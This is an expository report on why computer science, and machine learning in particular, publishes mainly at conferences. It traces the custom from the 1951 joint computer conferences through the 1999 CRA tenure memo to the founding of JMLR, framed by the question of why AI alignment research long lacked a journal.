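# Why computer science publishes in conferences, and why machine learning subfields rarely found journals

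## What journals and conferences do for a research field

In most sciences, researchers publish their finished work in journals, whose editors ask outside experts to judge each article before accepting it. Computer scientists more often publish at conferences. Reviewers choose the papers some months ahead, the authors present them over a few days, and the organisers publish them together as the conference's proceedings. Machine learning, the part of computer science that studies programs that improve with data, adopted this custom, as did most of its subfields.

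One of those subfields is AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values that their designers or users intend. Its problems include how to supervise a system whose work people cannot check. Alignment researchers had no journal for years. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that their new journal was open for submissions. The question is why the field went without one for so long.

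### The jobs of a publication system

A publication system has several jobs, and people who disagree about journals and conferences often have different ones in mind. It has to get results to the people who could use them and record who found what first, since credit depends on it. It also has to arrange for experts to judge the work, keep copies in libraries or on servers where readers can still find them in fifty years, and give researchers occasions to meet and argue.

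Although journals long handled most of these jobs (apart from the meeting), the jobs don't inherently belong together. In its 2019 essay *Background*, the publisher Mathematical Sciences Publishers (MSP) sorts them by how much they still depend on journals. It classes spreading, dating and archiving a result as legacy functions, which other means can now serve easily. In its view, journals are still needed for judging whether the result is sound, whether a given reader should spend time on it, and whether its author deserves a promotion or a grant.

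Computer science is an awkward case for the view that journals are indispensable, which one would expect MSP to hold because it publishes them. *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, a 2011 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, says that computer scientists typically assess the quality of research by whether a selective conference has accepted it. Somebody must still judge the research, but it need not be a journal's editors.

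The outcome of that judging is usually called certification, and readers, employers and funders all use it as a signal that a paper has passed expert review. The signal is imprecise because it covers both correctness and interest, and a correct proof may interest nobody. Sever (2023), in *Biomedical publishing*, complains that a journal's name has come to stand for quality, trust and importance at once, based on a decision that a few people made at a single moment. The name of a famous conference on a CV works the same way.

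MSP also lists a less obvious job, which it calls definition, where a journal marks out a subfield and gathers a community around it. Sever describes the same thing in biology, where editorial boards work with researchers in their area to develop standards for methods and for reporting data. MSP allows that something other than a journal could define a subfield, and an annual conference is an obvious candidate. A subfield without a journal may therefore still be well defined, though the absence tempts people to conclude that it isn't.

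### One paper at a journal

Suppose a researcher has proved that a training method converges to a good solution and has run two experiments to accompany the proof. Her manuscript is thirty pages long. Journals accept submissions all year, so she submits it to one the day she finishes.

An editor reads a submitted paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. Selective journals can reject more than half of their submissions this way, according to Sever. If the paper gets through, the editor looks for two or three referees who know the area. Each spends several hours on the manuscript and writes a report on its flaws, possible improvements and how much the result matters. The editor weighs the reports against their own reading, then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. A minor revision means rewriting some of the text, after which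 the author can expect acceptance. A major revision may require new experiments with no guarantee of acceptance, and the new version often goes back to the referees.

If a journal referee finds a gap in a proof, the author can take the time she needs to close it, and the same referee can then check the repair. After acceptance, the journal's staff typeset the article and give it a permanent identifier. If someone finds an error years later, the journal is responsible for publishing a correction or, in serious cases, retracting the article.

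Sever acknowledges that the process often goes less well than this. Months can pass while dozens of invited referees decline or don't answer, and a desperate editor may settle for anyone who seems vaguely qualified. The quality of review varies so much between journals that Sever thinks the label "peer reviewed" now has little value on its own.

Routine review by outside referees is also more recent than many people assume. The first scientific journal, *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, appeared in 1665, but *Science* did not routinely send papers to outside referees until after the 1950s, and *Nature* and *The Lancet* did not until the 1970s. The practice was still spreading when the first computer conferences met, so computing did not break with a centuries-old rule shared by every other science.

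### The same paper at a machine learning conference

The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year, and its organisers assemble a largely new program committee to review that year's papers in one batch.

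If our author prefers NeurIPS, she has to meet a fixed deadline, which for full papers at the 2026 conference was 6 May. Anyone who missed it had to wait for another conference or another year, so authors had a reason to submit work that was only nearly ready. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook limits the main text to nine pages, so she must cut two thirds of her manuscript from the main text. She can move the full proof to an appendix, but reviewers are not required to read supplementary material. She also removes her name because review is double-blind, meaning that she and the reviewers do not learn each other's identities.

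Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read. An area chair, whose role is much like a journal editor's, recommends reviewers for each paper and leads their discussion of it. The reviewers write comments, grade the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. She received these reviews on 22 July, with a note from the area chair on which objections mattered most.

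If one of the reviewers has found the gap in the proof, the author may describe the repair, or even report new results, in a reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review. She may not send a revised paper, and the reviewers still base their recommendation on the version from May. The reviewers and area chair discuss the paper with her from 27 July to 3 August, then among themselves for another week. On 24 September she learns whether it has been accepted.

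The main difference from a journal is that a conference can only accept or reject a paper, not ask for a revision and review it again. An author whose proof needs more than a short explanation gets a rejection, fixes the proof and submits the paper elsewhere, to reviewers who start from scratch. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its handbook not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because finding them could reveal the author. The reviewer who found the problem in the proof may never see whether the author fixed it.

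If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the author gets a tenth page, revises the text in light of the reviews and presents the work in December, as a poster or a talk, in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris. At least one author per paper must register to attend in person, and NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's acceptance if none of its authors registers and presents it. Machine learning conferences thus tie publication to presenting at a meeting, which journals don't require.

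A conference gives an author a decision within twenty weeks and an audience of people who work on similar problems. A journal gives her more space and a chance to revise, but no set date for a decision. Readers of conference proceedings get a large batch of recent work at once, in short papers, while journal readers get longer versions that have probably been checked more carefully. According to the Communications of the ACM piece, conference reviewers rarely go through proofs as thoroughly as journal referees do.

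Conference papers still count at least as much as journal papers in computing. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) wrote *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* for the Computing Research Association to advise institutions on how to judge computer scientists. They call reviewed conferences the field's primary place to publish, "on par with or preferred to journals", and point to acceptance rates that can fall below 20%. A low acceptance rate is better evidence of how many papers compete for a place than of how closely anyone read them.

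Authors can sometimes publish a paper in a journal and also present it at a conference. The NeurIPS (2026) journal track gives places at the December conference to 88 papers that journals had already reviewed on their own schedules. Eighty come from two machine learning journals, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*.

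### Preprints, workshops and the version of record

Anyone who cares about the new proof has probably read it long before December. Machine learning researchers usually post a paper as a preprint, a version that its authors make public before peer review or without it. Most post to the arXiv, a free public server that physicists began using in 1991. Its moderators screen out unsuitable material, but they do not check whether a proof is right.

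The arXiv thus separates jobs that a journal used to do in one step. Posting a preprint spreads the result that day and records its date. NeurIPS allows preprints partly so that authors can have this "date-stamp", and when its reviewers judge whether other work came first, they count arXiv papers the same as published ones. The server also keeps the paper available, but the author still lacks certification.

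One reason these jobs separate so cleanly is that storing and distributing papers has become cheap, while expert attention is still expensive. Sever, who is not neutral because he co-founded the biology preprint server bioRxiv, estimates that handling a preprint costs tens of dollars and rigorous journal review costs thousands, mostly for staff time. *Online Archives for Peer-Reviewed Journal Publications*, an early argument for online archives, concluded that journals would in future need to provide only peer review. Authors evidently still want that service. By Sever's figures, more than 70% of preprints later appear in peer-reviewed journals, typically with only minor changes.

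A preprint also leaves the author free to publish the paper formally later. She can do this only once, because archival publication creates the permanent, citable version of record, and she may not then publish the same work in another journal or conference. (The Alignment Journal has this rule, though like some other journals it makes an exception for work that substantially extends a conference paper.) In machine learning, a paper at a main conference counts as archival, which can cause problems for researchers who also publish in other fields. According to the Communications of the ACM piece, some leading biology journals refused work that had already appeared at RECOMB, a computational biology conference, so a researcher who followed computing's custom of publishing at conferences could lose the publication that biologists would have recognised.

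Workshops, which are small meetings on a single topic, avoid the problem. They usually run for a day or two alongside a large conference and are generally not archival. NeurIPS, for example, lets authors submit work they have already presented at a workshop. Review is also quick. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS suggested a submission date of 29 August and required organisers to send decisions by 29 September.

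Alignment researchers relied heavily on workshops, preprints and web forums. The founders of the Alignment Journal, who have an interest in showing that a journal is needed, argue that this served researchers badly. They say that workshops filter poorly for quality and don't give authors a formal publication to build a career on, while online forums give a few popular papers deep expert scrutiny and the rest very little. Alignment results were dated and reached readers quickly, and the founders concede the speed. Certification was in short supply, though the main conferences were open to at least some of the work.

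Why did computing, unlike the other sciences, come to let conferences certify finished work, and what can we infer about a field that has no journal? In biology, one might guess that researchers who had never set up a journal for their specialty might not yet agree on what good work in it looks like. In machine learning, the lack of a journal could mean much less, since a subfield can have settled methods and a full program of conference papers without needing one. Alignment was a young field that grew up largely inside machine learning, so both explanations fit it, and we can't tell from the missing journal alone which is right.

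## How conferences became the main place to publish, 1951 to 1999

Computing had journals early. *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation* first appeared in 1943, and in 1946 it published a description of ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, started one journal in 1954 and another in 1958. By 1968 a British list of computing periodicals had 480 titles, so a shortage of journals can't be the whole reason computer scientists turned to conferences.

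These dates come from an undergraduate history thesis at North Carolina State University. Bouma-Sims (2021), in *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, found almost no earlier historical research on the question, although computer scientists had argued about it for years. He read old proceedings, newsletters, calls for papers and oral histories, and interviewed only eight professors, all Americans who had finished their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. None of them was doing research in the 1950s or 1960s. The thesis covers only the United States, and he could not get into some archives because of the pandemic.

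Bouma-Sims also counted the conference papers in dblp, a bibliographic database for computer science. In October 2020 they made up just over half of its records (2,520,597 of 4,893,920). Conferences are much less prominent in electrical engineering, computing's closest relative. In a 2019 ranking of that field's most influential publications, only four of the top fifty were conference proceedings, and two of those were also listed under computer science.

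People have offered four explanations. Journals may have been too slow for such a fast-moving field, or word processing may have made proceedings cheap enough to replace them. Perhaps the early authors worked in industry and had little need for a journal's prestige. Or computer scientists may have started publishing in conferences more or less by accident and then found it hard to switch.

### The joint computer conferences

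In December 1951 two American engineering societies, which had planned the event with ACM, held a joint computer conference in Philadelphia. Few electronic computers existed, and the organisers mainly wanted the people who had built and used them to share their experience. The papers were about five pages long. Speakers came in roughly equal numbers from universities and from industrial or government laboratories.

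The organisers took trouble over the proceedings, which had three typeset columns, photographs and a transcript of the discussion. They wrote in the introduction that a published account would be of "permanent value". Such proceedings were unusual. A year earlier the same two societies had met in Atlantic City to discuss electron tubes for computers and had published no proceedings. Some of the speakers later turned their talks into journal articles, but one talk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology survives only as a typewritten report to the Office of Naval Research. Bouma-Sims thinks most early computing meetings were like the one in Atlantic City.

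The joint conferences continued, usually twice a year, until 1987, and their organisers gradually added other features of a journal. In 1961 they printed the names of everyone who had reviewed abstracts. By 1963 individuals and libraries could buy back volumes. By the autumn of 1966 at the latest, authors had to submit five copies of a complete paper for review. The largest computer conference was reviewing full papers before *Nature* routinely sent manuscripts to outside referees.

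Some authors already treated these proceedings as the final place to publish their work. At the autumn 1966 conference, W. Morven Gentleman of Bell Telephone Laboratories and G. Sande of Princeton presented a fifteen-page survey of the fast Fourier transform, then a new method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. They never republished it in a journal. Within three years, at least 26 papers in the main American computing journals had cited it. By 2021, ACM's own index listed 112 citations, compared with at least 1,120 for the most cited article in the October 1966 issue of the *Journal of the ACM*. Bouma-Sims picked the Fourier paper because it was influential, so it shows only that a conference paper could do well without a journal version, and he doesn't claim that this was yet the normal path.

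At one of the 1961 conferences, almost all the authors worked for organisations such as IBM or the RAND Corporation, and much the same was true in 1966. Bouma-Sims suggests that industrial researchers cared less than academics about publishing in journals and were happy to treat a conference paper as the final version of their work. One of his eight interviewees, who had spent most of a career in a corporate laboratory, remembered conferences as more like marketing events than places for sharing essential results. This is one person's account of a later period, though the author lists also fit Bouma-Sims's suggestion.

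Authors from industry help to explain how conference publishing began, but not why it lasted. By 1979 many of the papers at ACM's annual conference came from universities, and conferences kept gaining importance as academics replaced engineers from industry. Electrical engineering also counts against this explanation, because electrical engineers continued to publish their important work in journals even though more than half of the talks at the Atlantic City meeting came from companies such as RCA, IBM and Raytheon.

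### Specialist groups and slow journals

In 1960 ACM changed its bylaws so that members with a common interest could form a special interest group, which governed itself and managed its own money. These groups started with typed newsletters and soon began holding conferences. The group for computer science education printed a call for papers in its fourth newsletter, in 1969, and by the following year had sent every member a proceedings of 18 papers. By June 1979 ACM had 31 active groups.

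Most early specialist conferences were modest. Their papers were often only a few pages long, and the first conference on computer graphics published only abstracts. Bouma-Sims doubts that researchers in this period preferred such conferences for their finished work, but alternatives were slow to appear.

ACM's monthly journal, *Communications of the ACM*, had become so popular that accepted papers waited more than a year to appear, according to a former director of publications. ACM asked its members for advice about its journals in 1969, set up a publications board in 1971 and launched its first specialised journal, on mathematical software, in 1975. Journals on databases and programming languages followed in 1976 and 1979. Starting a journal was difficult partly because ACM sent all its journals to all its members, so even a journal for a small specialty was a decision for the whole society.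 A special interest group, by contrast, could form one year and hold a conference the next. In the 1970s, a new area of computing might therefore have had a conference but no journal simply because of ACM's distribution rules.

Some authors probably chose to avoid the main journal. The proposal for the database journal listed 52 papers from three meetings in 1974 and argued that many of them would have gone to *Communications* if there had been fewer other places to publish. Bouma-Sims points out that anyone proposing a new journal has a reason to exaggerate, but the proposal is still evidence that people were content to leave good papers in proceedings.

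Computer science publishing grew rapidly in the 1980s. The dblp database lists 364 conferences and workshops for all the years before 1980, and 1,360 for 1980 to 1990. Journal articles increased too, from about 45,000 before 1980 to more than 80,000 in the following decade. Conference papers nearly caught up with journal articles in 1986 and overtook them in 1988. But dblp's coverage of early meetings is incomplete. It omits the first sixteen conferences on computer science education, so the rise of conferences may look steeper than it was.

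Bouma-Sims doubts that computer science turned to conferences simply because there were too many papers for the journals, since other young and fast-moving fields, such as genetics, also produced far more research than before and did not move to conferences.

### Grudin's account of cheap proceedings

The most detailed rival account comes from Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher who edited ACM's journal on human-computer interaction from 1997 to 2003. During those years, senior colleagues often told him that journals were irrelevant. In *Conferences, Community, and Technology* (Grudin, 2010), he tried to explain how they had come to think so, starting with word processing.

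Before the 1980s, organisers who wanted printed proceedings at the meeting had to pay for typesetting or paste figures onto typewritten pages. By the early 1980s most computer scientists had text editors or word processors and decent printers, so organisers could send them formatting instructions and leave them most of the work. Switching from hardcover to paperback saved organisers more money. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had inexpensive proceedings ready in advance from 1983. After 1985 few major computing conferences still produced theirs after the event.

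Extra copies of the proceedings now cost very little, so ACM printed many more than the attendees needed and tried to sell the surplus to libraries. Some special interest groups mailed the proceedings to thousands of members. Anyone else could order a volume by post, even years later, for about what it had cost to print, and Grudin thinks this may have mattered most. Conference papers had once reached few people beyond the attendees. This wider access came more than a decade before ACM opened its online library in 1997.

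Once their papers reached more readers and remained available longer, conferences had reasons to become more selective. Libraries were more likely to buy thin volumes of good papers, and authors took more care over work that libraries would keep. Many researchers also liked small meetings where everybody heard the same talks, and keeping a meeting small as submissions increased meant rejecting more of them. The 1982 meeting that led to CHI accepted 45% of submissions. CHI's median acceptance rate was 27% over its first thirteen years and 22% over the next thirteen, when no year was above 25%. Meanwhile, computer scientists at many American universities persuaded colleagues in other departments to give weight to papers from very selective conferences, and an acceptance rate of 25% was a convenient cutoff.

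The last step was a change in the rules on republication. In the 1980s ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the other large society in the field, allowed authors to republish a conference paper in a journal, word for word if the journal agreed. Once proceedings were easy to obtain, printing the same paper twice looked wasteful, and people began to call it self-plagiarism. Both societies dropped the policy in the late 1980s. Authors who wanted a journal article now needed substantial new material, and editors and reviewers kept asking for more. Some rejected even a merger of two related conference papers. Authors who had already put their best work into the conference paper had less reason to write a journal version, and many never did.

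Grudin returned to the subject in 2013. *Journal-Conference Interaction and the Competitive Exclusion Principle* describes five differences between journals and conferences that existed in computer science through the 1970s and had since disappeared or begun to disappear.

| | Journals | Conferences | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation | Wide | Limited | ACM sold surplus proceedings cheaply, then put them online |
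| Permanence | Archival | Ephemeral | Readers could obtain old proceedings years later |
| Selection | Selective | Inclusive | Some conferences came to accept a smaller share of papers than leading journals |
| Length | Open | Limited | Some conferences dropped page limits, while journals came under pressure to shorten articles |
| Reviewing | Open-ended | Driven by deadlines | Some conferences added a full round of revision |

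Grudin then applied the ecological principle that two species living in the same way in the same place cannot coexist for long, and the weaker one dies out or changes how it lives. He argued that conferences had moved into the journals' niche and become "complete competitors", so computer science journals might fade away, or senior researchers might push conferences back into their old role. Conferences and journals could also merge, which species rarely can, and he thought a hybrid of the two was the most promising result.

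Journals and conferences in computing have coexisted for decades, so the principle works better as a description of rivalry than as a law. Conferences traditionally brought a community together, and Grudin argues that a meeting that rejects three quarters of submissions does this poorly, especially since many people can get travel money only if they are presenting. He contrasts this with the annual neuroscience conference, which had 15,000 presentations and 30,000 participants and left it to journals to certify good work. Membership of ACM's special interest groups fell from 103,489 in 1990 to 39,886 in 2012, while the number of people in computing grew about tenfold over roughly the same period. The artificial intelligence group shrank from 8,955 members to 977. Grudin rules out the web as the cause because the steepest fall came between 1990 and 1995, but membership of a society can decline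 for many reasons, and he doesn't isolate the effect of high rejection rates.

Bouma-Sims complains that Grudin offers no historical evidence. He cites a shorter version of the argument, Grudin's *Technology, Conferences and Community* (2011). He also found evidence that doesn't fit the argument. The IEEE Computer Society was advertising its proceedings aggressively well before word processors were common, and its 1973 catalogue offered volumes going back to 1967. None of the eight interviewees mentioned word processing or cheaper printing. Most of them remembered conferences as important from the start of their careers, and one said conferences were important in both 1980 and 2020.

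The complaint is largely fair. Even the longer 2010 paper, which gives acceptance rates and dates, has no figures for how many surplus volumes ACM sold or who bought them. But the thesis undermines Grudin's account less than it first appears to. His account is about ACM, and Bouma-Sims found that in the 1970s ACM marketed its old proceedings much less than the IEEE Computer Society did. Young researchers in 1980 would also have had little reason to notice the cost of printing a book. And one interviewee, who worked in artificial intelligence, remembered a journal article counting for perhaps twice as much as a conference paper early in their career. By this person's account, the leading conferences in artificial intelligence and machine learning overtook the journals as the 1980s went on. This is one person's memory, but it comes from the part of computing most relevant to this report.

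### Speed and path dependence

Grudin doesn't believe that speed was the fundamental reason computer scientists came to publish at conferences, though it is the reason they tend to give. Most of the eight professors gave it too, though none with much conviction. Researchers in physics and neuroscience were in just as much of a hurry, and they kept their journals. Computer scientists in Europe and Asia also kept theirs for decades, though they worked in the same fast-moving field as the Americans. Grudin thinks this was because professional societies there did not sell old proceedings cheaply, so an author who wanted to be read later still needed a journal.

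Grudin's best evidence is the comparison with Europe and Asia. The field is the same but the countries differ, so it is hard to argue that computing's pace alone caused the shift to conferences. The comparison is weaker support for his own theory, because America differed in more than the price of its proceedings. It had also had the joint conferences, with their industrial authors and permanent records, since the 1950s. Separating these causes would require a similar history of computing in another country, which Bouma-Sims did not attempt.

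Publication speed might still explain differences within American computing. When *Communications of the ACM* had a queue of more than a year, the *Journal of the ACM*, which mostly published theory, had one of about three months. Theorists also kept the habit of writing up their conference papers for journals longer than other computer scientists did. Perhaps the shorter wait made the habit easier to keep, but theorists had also learned their customs from mathematicians, which could explain it too.

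Bouma-Sims's own answer is path dependence, an economics term for outcomes that depend on earlier events and can't be explained by present conditions alone. The title of his thesis gives the example of which side of the road to drive on. Either side would work, but once everyone else drives on the right, a driver who prefers the left gains nothing by switching.

The joint conferences made it respectable to publish finished work only in proceedings while the field was small and many of its authors came from industry. The special interest groups then created conferences for new specialties faster than ACM could create journals. When large numbers of new researchers arrived in the 1980s, their advisers told them to publish where the good papers already were, which made those conferences even more prestigious. By the time a specialty got its own journal, people who had built a reputation at conferences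 had little reason to switch to it.

Path dependence fits the facts, but it would fit many other facts too, since every field has a history. Bouma-Sims admits that "because that is just what it does" is an unsatisfying explanation for computing's reliance on conferences. The theory can be tested, though, because it implies that people should keep a custom even when they would prefer a different one. Four of the eight professors said that conferences would ideally be for preliminary results and journals for finished work. Bouma-Sims found them resigned to the existing system.

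Path dependence alone, though, doesn't explain what started the process or what kept it going, and the other explanations help with both. Industrial authors plausibly started it. Cheap proceedings and the end of verbatim republication made it easier to stop at the conference paper and harder to go on to a journal, and conferences' quick decisions gave each author a reason to publish there like everyone else. The evidence is too limited to be confident how much each factor contributed. It does suggest that computer scientists never collectively decided that conferences were better, and that fields which later grew out of computer science inherited a custom whose original causes had mostly gone.

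### The 1994 report and the 1999 memo

Universities were slower than computer scientists to accept conferences as the main place to publish. Tenure committees, which decide whether young professors get permanent appointments, were used to counting journal articles. The National Science Foundation worried that this put researchers who built and tested computer systems at a disadvantage, and it asked for a study. A National Research Council committee led by Lawrence Snyder of the University of Washington produced *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994).

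In July 1992 a National Research Council committee sent a questionnaire to about 900 academics, found by asking experimental computer scientists to name others. About 220 replied. A substantial majority thought conferences were the best way to have an intellectual impact, mainly because they were timely. A large majority also thought journals were much better for gaining recognition from their university. One assistant professor reported doing less experimental work to write the more theoretical journal papers that the university rewarded. The committee warned that unhappy people may have been more likely to reply, and it had not surveyed theorists, so the replies cover only experimental computing.

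Both the report and a later memo relied on Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina to explain why experimental computer science needs different standards from, say, experimental biology. Brooks argued that biologists study nature, where any newly discovered fact is a contribution, however small. Computing is a "synthetic field", in which researchers study things that people have made. Anybody can write a new program, so being new isn't enough, and "one must show that the creation is better" than what existed before. The new program might be faster, use less memory or do something that no earlier system could.

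Computer scientists disagreed about how to value such work. Snyder asked about twenty of them whether a professor should get tenure for inventing the computer mouse. Experimentalists tended to say yes and theorists no.

Brooks's argument is a good reason not to judge an engineer by the number of articles she has written, but a weaker reason to prefer conferences. A journal can also publish a comparison between an old system and a new one, and can give the author more pages for it. The case for conferences had to be practical, and the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, made it five years later.

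In August 1999 the Computing Research Association's board approved a short memo by Snyder, David Patterson of Berkeley and Jeffrey Ullman of Stanford. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* gives three reasons why experimentalists prefer conferences. Papers get into print sooner ("7 months vs 1-2 years"), authors can present their work to their peers, and review is more complete, with four or five evaluations per paper compared with two or three at a journal. Snyder, Patterson and Ullman conceded only that conference papers have strict page limits and leave little time for polishing.

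These claims came from the 1994 report, whose committee Snyder had chaired, so the memo should not count as independent confirmation. The memo's claim about speed was cautious, since the report had put the average wait at leading journals at more than two years. The memo's numbers for reviews are also close to the report's. According to the report, a recent computer architecture conference averaged 4.4 reviews for each of 209 submissions, while journals usually asked three referees, one of whom often failed to deliver a review.

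The National Research Council committee was less sure than Snyder and his co-authors that a larger number of reviews made for a more complete review. It found that journal referees concentrated on whether the results were right and the weaknesses could be fixed, while conference reviewers gave more attention to whether the work was important and timely. It also described the lack of any check on revised papers as the major disadvantage of conference review. At two leading ACM journals, about half of the published papers had needed a second review. A few conferences had tried to address this through "shepherding", in which a program committee member works with the authors and reads the revised paper before publication. Snyder and his co-authors mentioned none of this in their 1999 memo, which made conferences look better than the evidence in the committee's earlier report did.

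The report also notes that in 1994 many libraries still had incomplete collections of conference proceedings, or none, which is a problem for Grudin's argument. Experimentalists already preferred conferences by then, so complete library collections can't have been what persuaded them. Grudin acknowledged that libraries were slow to buy proceedings, but his argument may still hold because copies also went to attendees and to members of the special interest groups, who together probably included most of the people working on a given topic.

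The memo made an exception for theorists, whose research resembled mathematics and usually consisted of theorems and proofs. Theorists also thought highly of conferences, but they had "a long tradition of completing, revising, and extending conference papers" for journals, and a traditional tenure committee could judge them more easily. Two professors in the same department could therefore have very different publication lists because their specialties had different customs.

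Grudin thinks the memo gave official recognition to a change that had already happened. By the end of the 1990s, top universities were hiring new professors who had no journal publications. Bouma-Sims agrees that the memo was meant to describe the field to administrators, not to reform it. Even so, a department head defending a candidate with few journal articles could now show the dean a statement from the field's own association. Ten years later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued against the custom the memo defended. But the guidance that Amato and colleagues wrote for the association in 2025 still ranks reviewed conferences at least as highly as journals.

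## Machine learning's first journals, JMLR and the arXiv, 1986 to 2008

Machine learning researchers founded journals while their field was young, as conference papers were overtaking journal articles in computer science as a whole. They had met at workshops every other summer since 1980. In 1986 they started *Machine Learning*, and two more journals followed by 1993. In 2001, most of the editorial board of *Machine Learning* resigned over what the journal charged readers and backed a free rival, which suggests that they still considered journals important.

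### Three journals in seven years

In *On Machine Learning*, the new journal's opening editorial, Pat Langley (1986) explained why the field needed its own journal. *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science* already published papers on learning, but fewer than he expected from such an active field. He hoped that a separate journal would encourage better research and give researchers a stronger sense of community, which is the job that MSP calls definition.

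Langley thought machine learning was as hard to define as artificial intelligence, and described only its "central tendency", which he expected might change. In 1986 that meant programs that worked with symbols more than numbers and relied on rules of thumb. Most machine learning has since moved away from both. He was much firmer about what made a good paper. He expected most authors to describe a running program that improved over time, but "yet another program" was not enough. The paper also had to draw out a principle that applied beyond the one system, and give enough detail for readers to rebuild and test the system.

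The journal set standards for a field whose subject was still unsettled, which counts against the view that a field must mature before it can have a journal. But machine learning in 1986 was an unusual branch of computing. Langley placed it closer to artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology than to mainstream computer science, and some of its founders may have brought a respect for journals from psychology.

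*Neural Computation* served people whom Langley's description mostly left out. Terrence Sejnowski, its first editor, announced it in August 1988 in the AIList Digest (1988), a mailing list for AI researchers, and the first issue appeared in spring 1989, according to the catalogue of Texas A&M University Libraries. Sejnowski wanted to bring together research on brains and brain-inspired computers from neuroscience, physics, psychology, engineering and several other disciplines. He also wanted the journal to be quick to read, so research papers were limited to 2,000 words, four figures and ten citations, which is tighter than many conferences. MIT Press charged institutions $90 a year.

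The third journal, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), dealt with cost and delay by using the internet. Steven Minton conceived it in 1992, so some accounts give that as its founding date. According to JAIR's own history, it opened for submissions on 15 June 1993 and published its first article that August. It covered all of artificial intelligence, though Langley and other machine learning researchers advised on its design. It was free to read online and had no budget. Volunteers did the work, the field's professional association paid the initial legal costs, and a NASA research centre helped with administration. Morgan Kaufmann, a commercial publisher, agreed to sell printed volumes of the same articles.

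### Kaelbling's free journal

By the late 1990s *Machine Learning* had a backlog. Its Dutch owner, Kluwer Academic Publishers, allotted it a fixed number of pages a year. The journal's executive editor, Robert Holte, told Gavaghan (2001), in *The future's bright, the future's online*, that papers waited months for space after months in review. Some could be out of date by the time anyone read them. Holte had suggested JAIR to Kluwer as a model more than two years before the board resigned.

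Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sat on the journal's editorial board. She told Gavaghan that she found it offensive for the board to do the work that made the journal good while the publisher took the profit and papers piled up. She was the first to resign, in 1999 or 2000 (accounts differ). She considered several replacements for the journal, including a seal of approval that a group of experts could give to any paper, wherever it had appeared. This would have separated certification from publication, but she chose to copy JAIR instead.

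The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) had a website by 23 June 2000. The nearest thing to a founding plan is the announcement that Kaelbling's team sent to mailing lists on 8 August, which JMLR reproduces in its official history. In it, the team named 17 action editors, who would choose reviewers for each submission and lead its review. The team also promised reviews within six weeks and online publication as soon as the author delivered a final version. The announcement didn't mention that the articles would be free, although free access was the journal's main purpose. Kaelbling's team may have thought that speed would attract more authors.

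JMLR's first papers came out that October, including some that authors had withdrawn from *Machine Learning*. A year later it had published only 14.

### The resignations of 2001

On 8 October 2001 Michael Jordan, a professor at Berkeley, emailed machine learning researchers a letter of resignation with forty names on it. *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) includes the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Daphne Koller and Stuart Russell, as well as Kaelbling, who had already left the board. *Spreading the Gospel of Free Science* (Thompson, 2001), a Boston Globe report, gives the number as 39, about two thirds of the board, probably because it leaves Kaelbling out.

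The forty wrote that fifteen years earlier, when papers were hard to circulate, a commercial publisher such as Kluwer had been a good way to get them to readers. The internet had changed that. *Machine Learning* now cost institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120, which shut out researchers who could not pay. Authors received none of this money, so they could at least expect their papers to be distributed as widely as possible. The forty also objected to a third party making money by restricting communication between authors and readers.

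The table compares the two journals' terms at about the time of the letter.

| | *Machine Learning* | JMLR |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Kluwer | A non-profit company that the editors founded |
| Reading online | Free from acceptance until printing, then by subscription | Free permanently |
| Yearly price for institutions | $1,050 | Nothing online; MIT Press sold a print edition |
| Copyright | Kluwer | The author |
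| Posting on the author's own website | Kluwer began to allow it in 2001 | Always allowed |

JMLR was more than a year old and struggling for recognition when the forty editors resigned, though some later accounts say they founded it. MIT Press had sold fewer than 100 print subscriptions, according to Thompson. The editors brought JMLR their reputation, which mattered because a tenure committee might ignore a young professor's article in an unknown online journal. Gavaghan saw the resignation letter as a message to such committees that JMLR now had the people who had made *Machine Learning* respected.

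Holte stayed and replied within the week. *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* (Holte, 2001) argued that the journal's articles were already open to everyone. Kluwer posted each paper, free to read, from its acceptance until it appeared in print, and authors could put copies on their own websites. Holte also thought the field produced enough good research for two journals.

Holte was right that access had improved, but it was still less secure than JMLR's. Once an issue was in print, a reader without a subscription could read a paper only if its author had posted a copy and kept it online. The concessions were also very recent. Kluwer had made the first in July, and Gavaghan and Thompson both date the second to after the resignations, although Holte presented it as part of a year of improvements.

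Kluwer answered on 19 October. In Kluwer Academic Publishers' *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001), the company pointed to more than 1,300 pages a year, a rejection rate of over 55% and growing print subscriptions. It promised libraries over 15% more content in 2002 for a price rise of less than 5%. It also listed services such as promotion and copyediting. (Stuart Shieber, who later published JMLR's print edition, maintains that Kluwer did not copyedit the articles at all.)

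Kluwer argued that revenue from successful journals such as *Machine Learning* helped to fund new projects that might not otherwise have started. It published more than 25 journals in artificial intelligence, some for small specialties such as artificial intelligence and law. The company had an interest in making this argument and gave no figures. Still, a commercial publisher can run a specialist journal at a loss for some years, while a free journal on JMLR's model needs its own volunteers from the start. For a small subfield, finding those volunteers could be harder than finding a publisher willing to take the loss.

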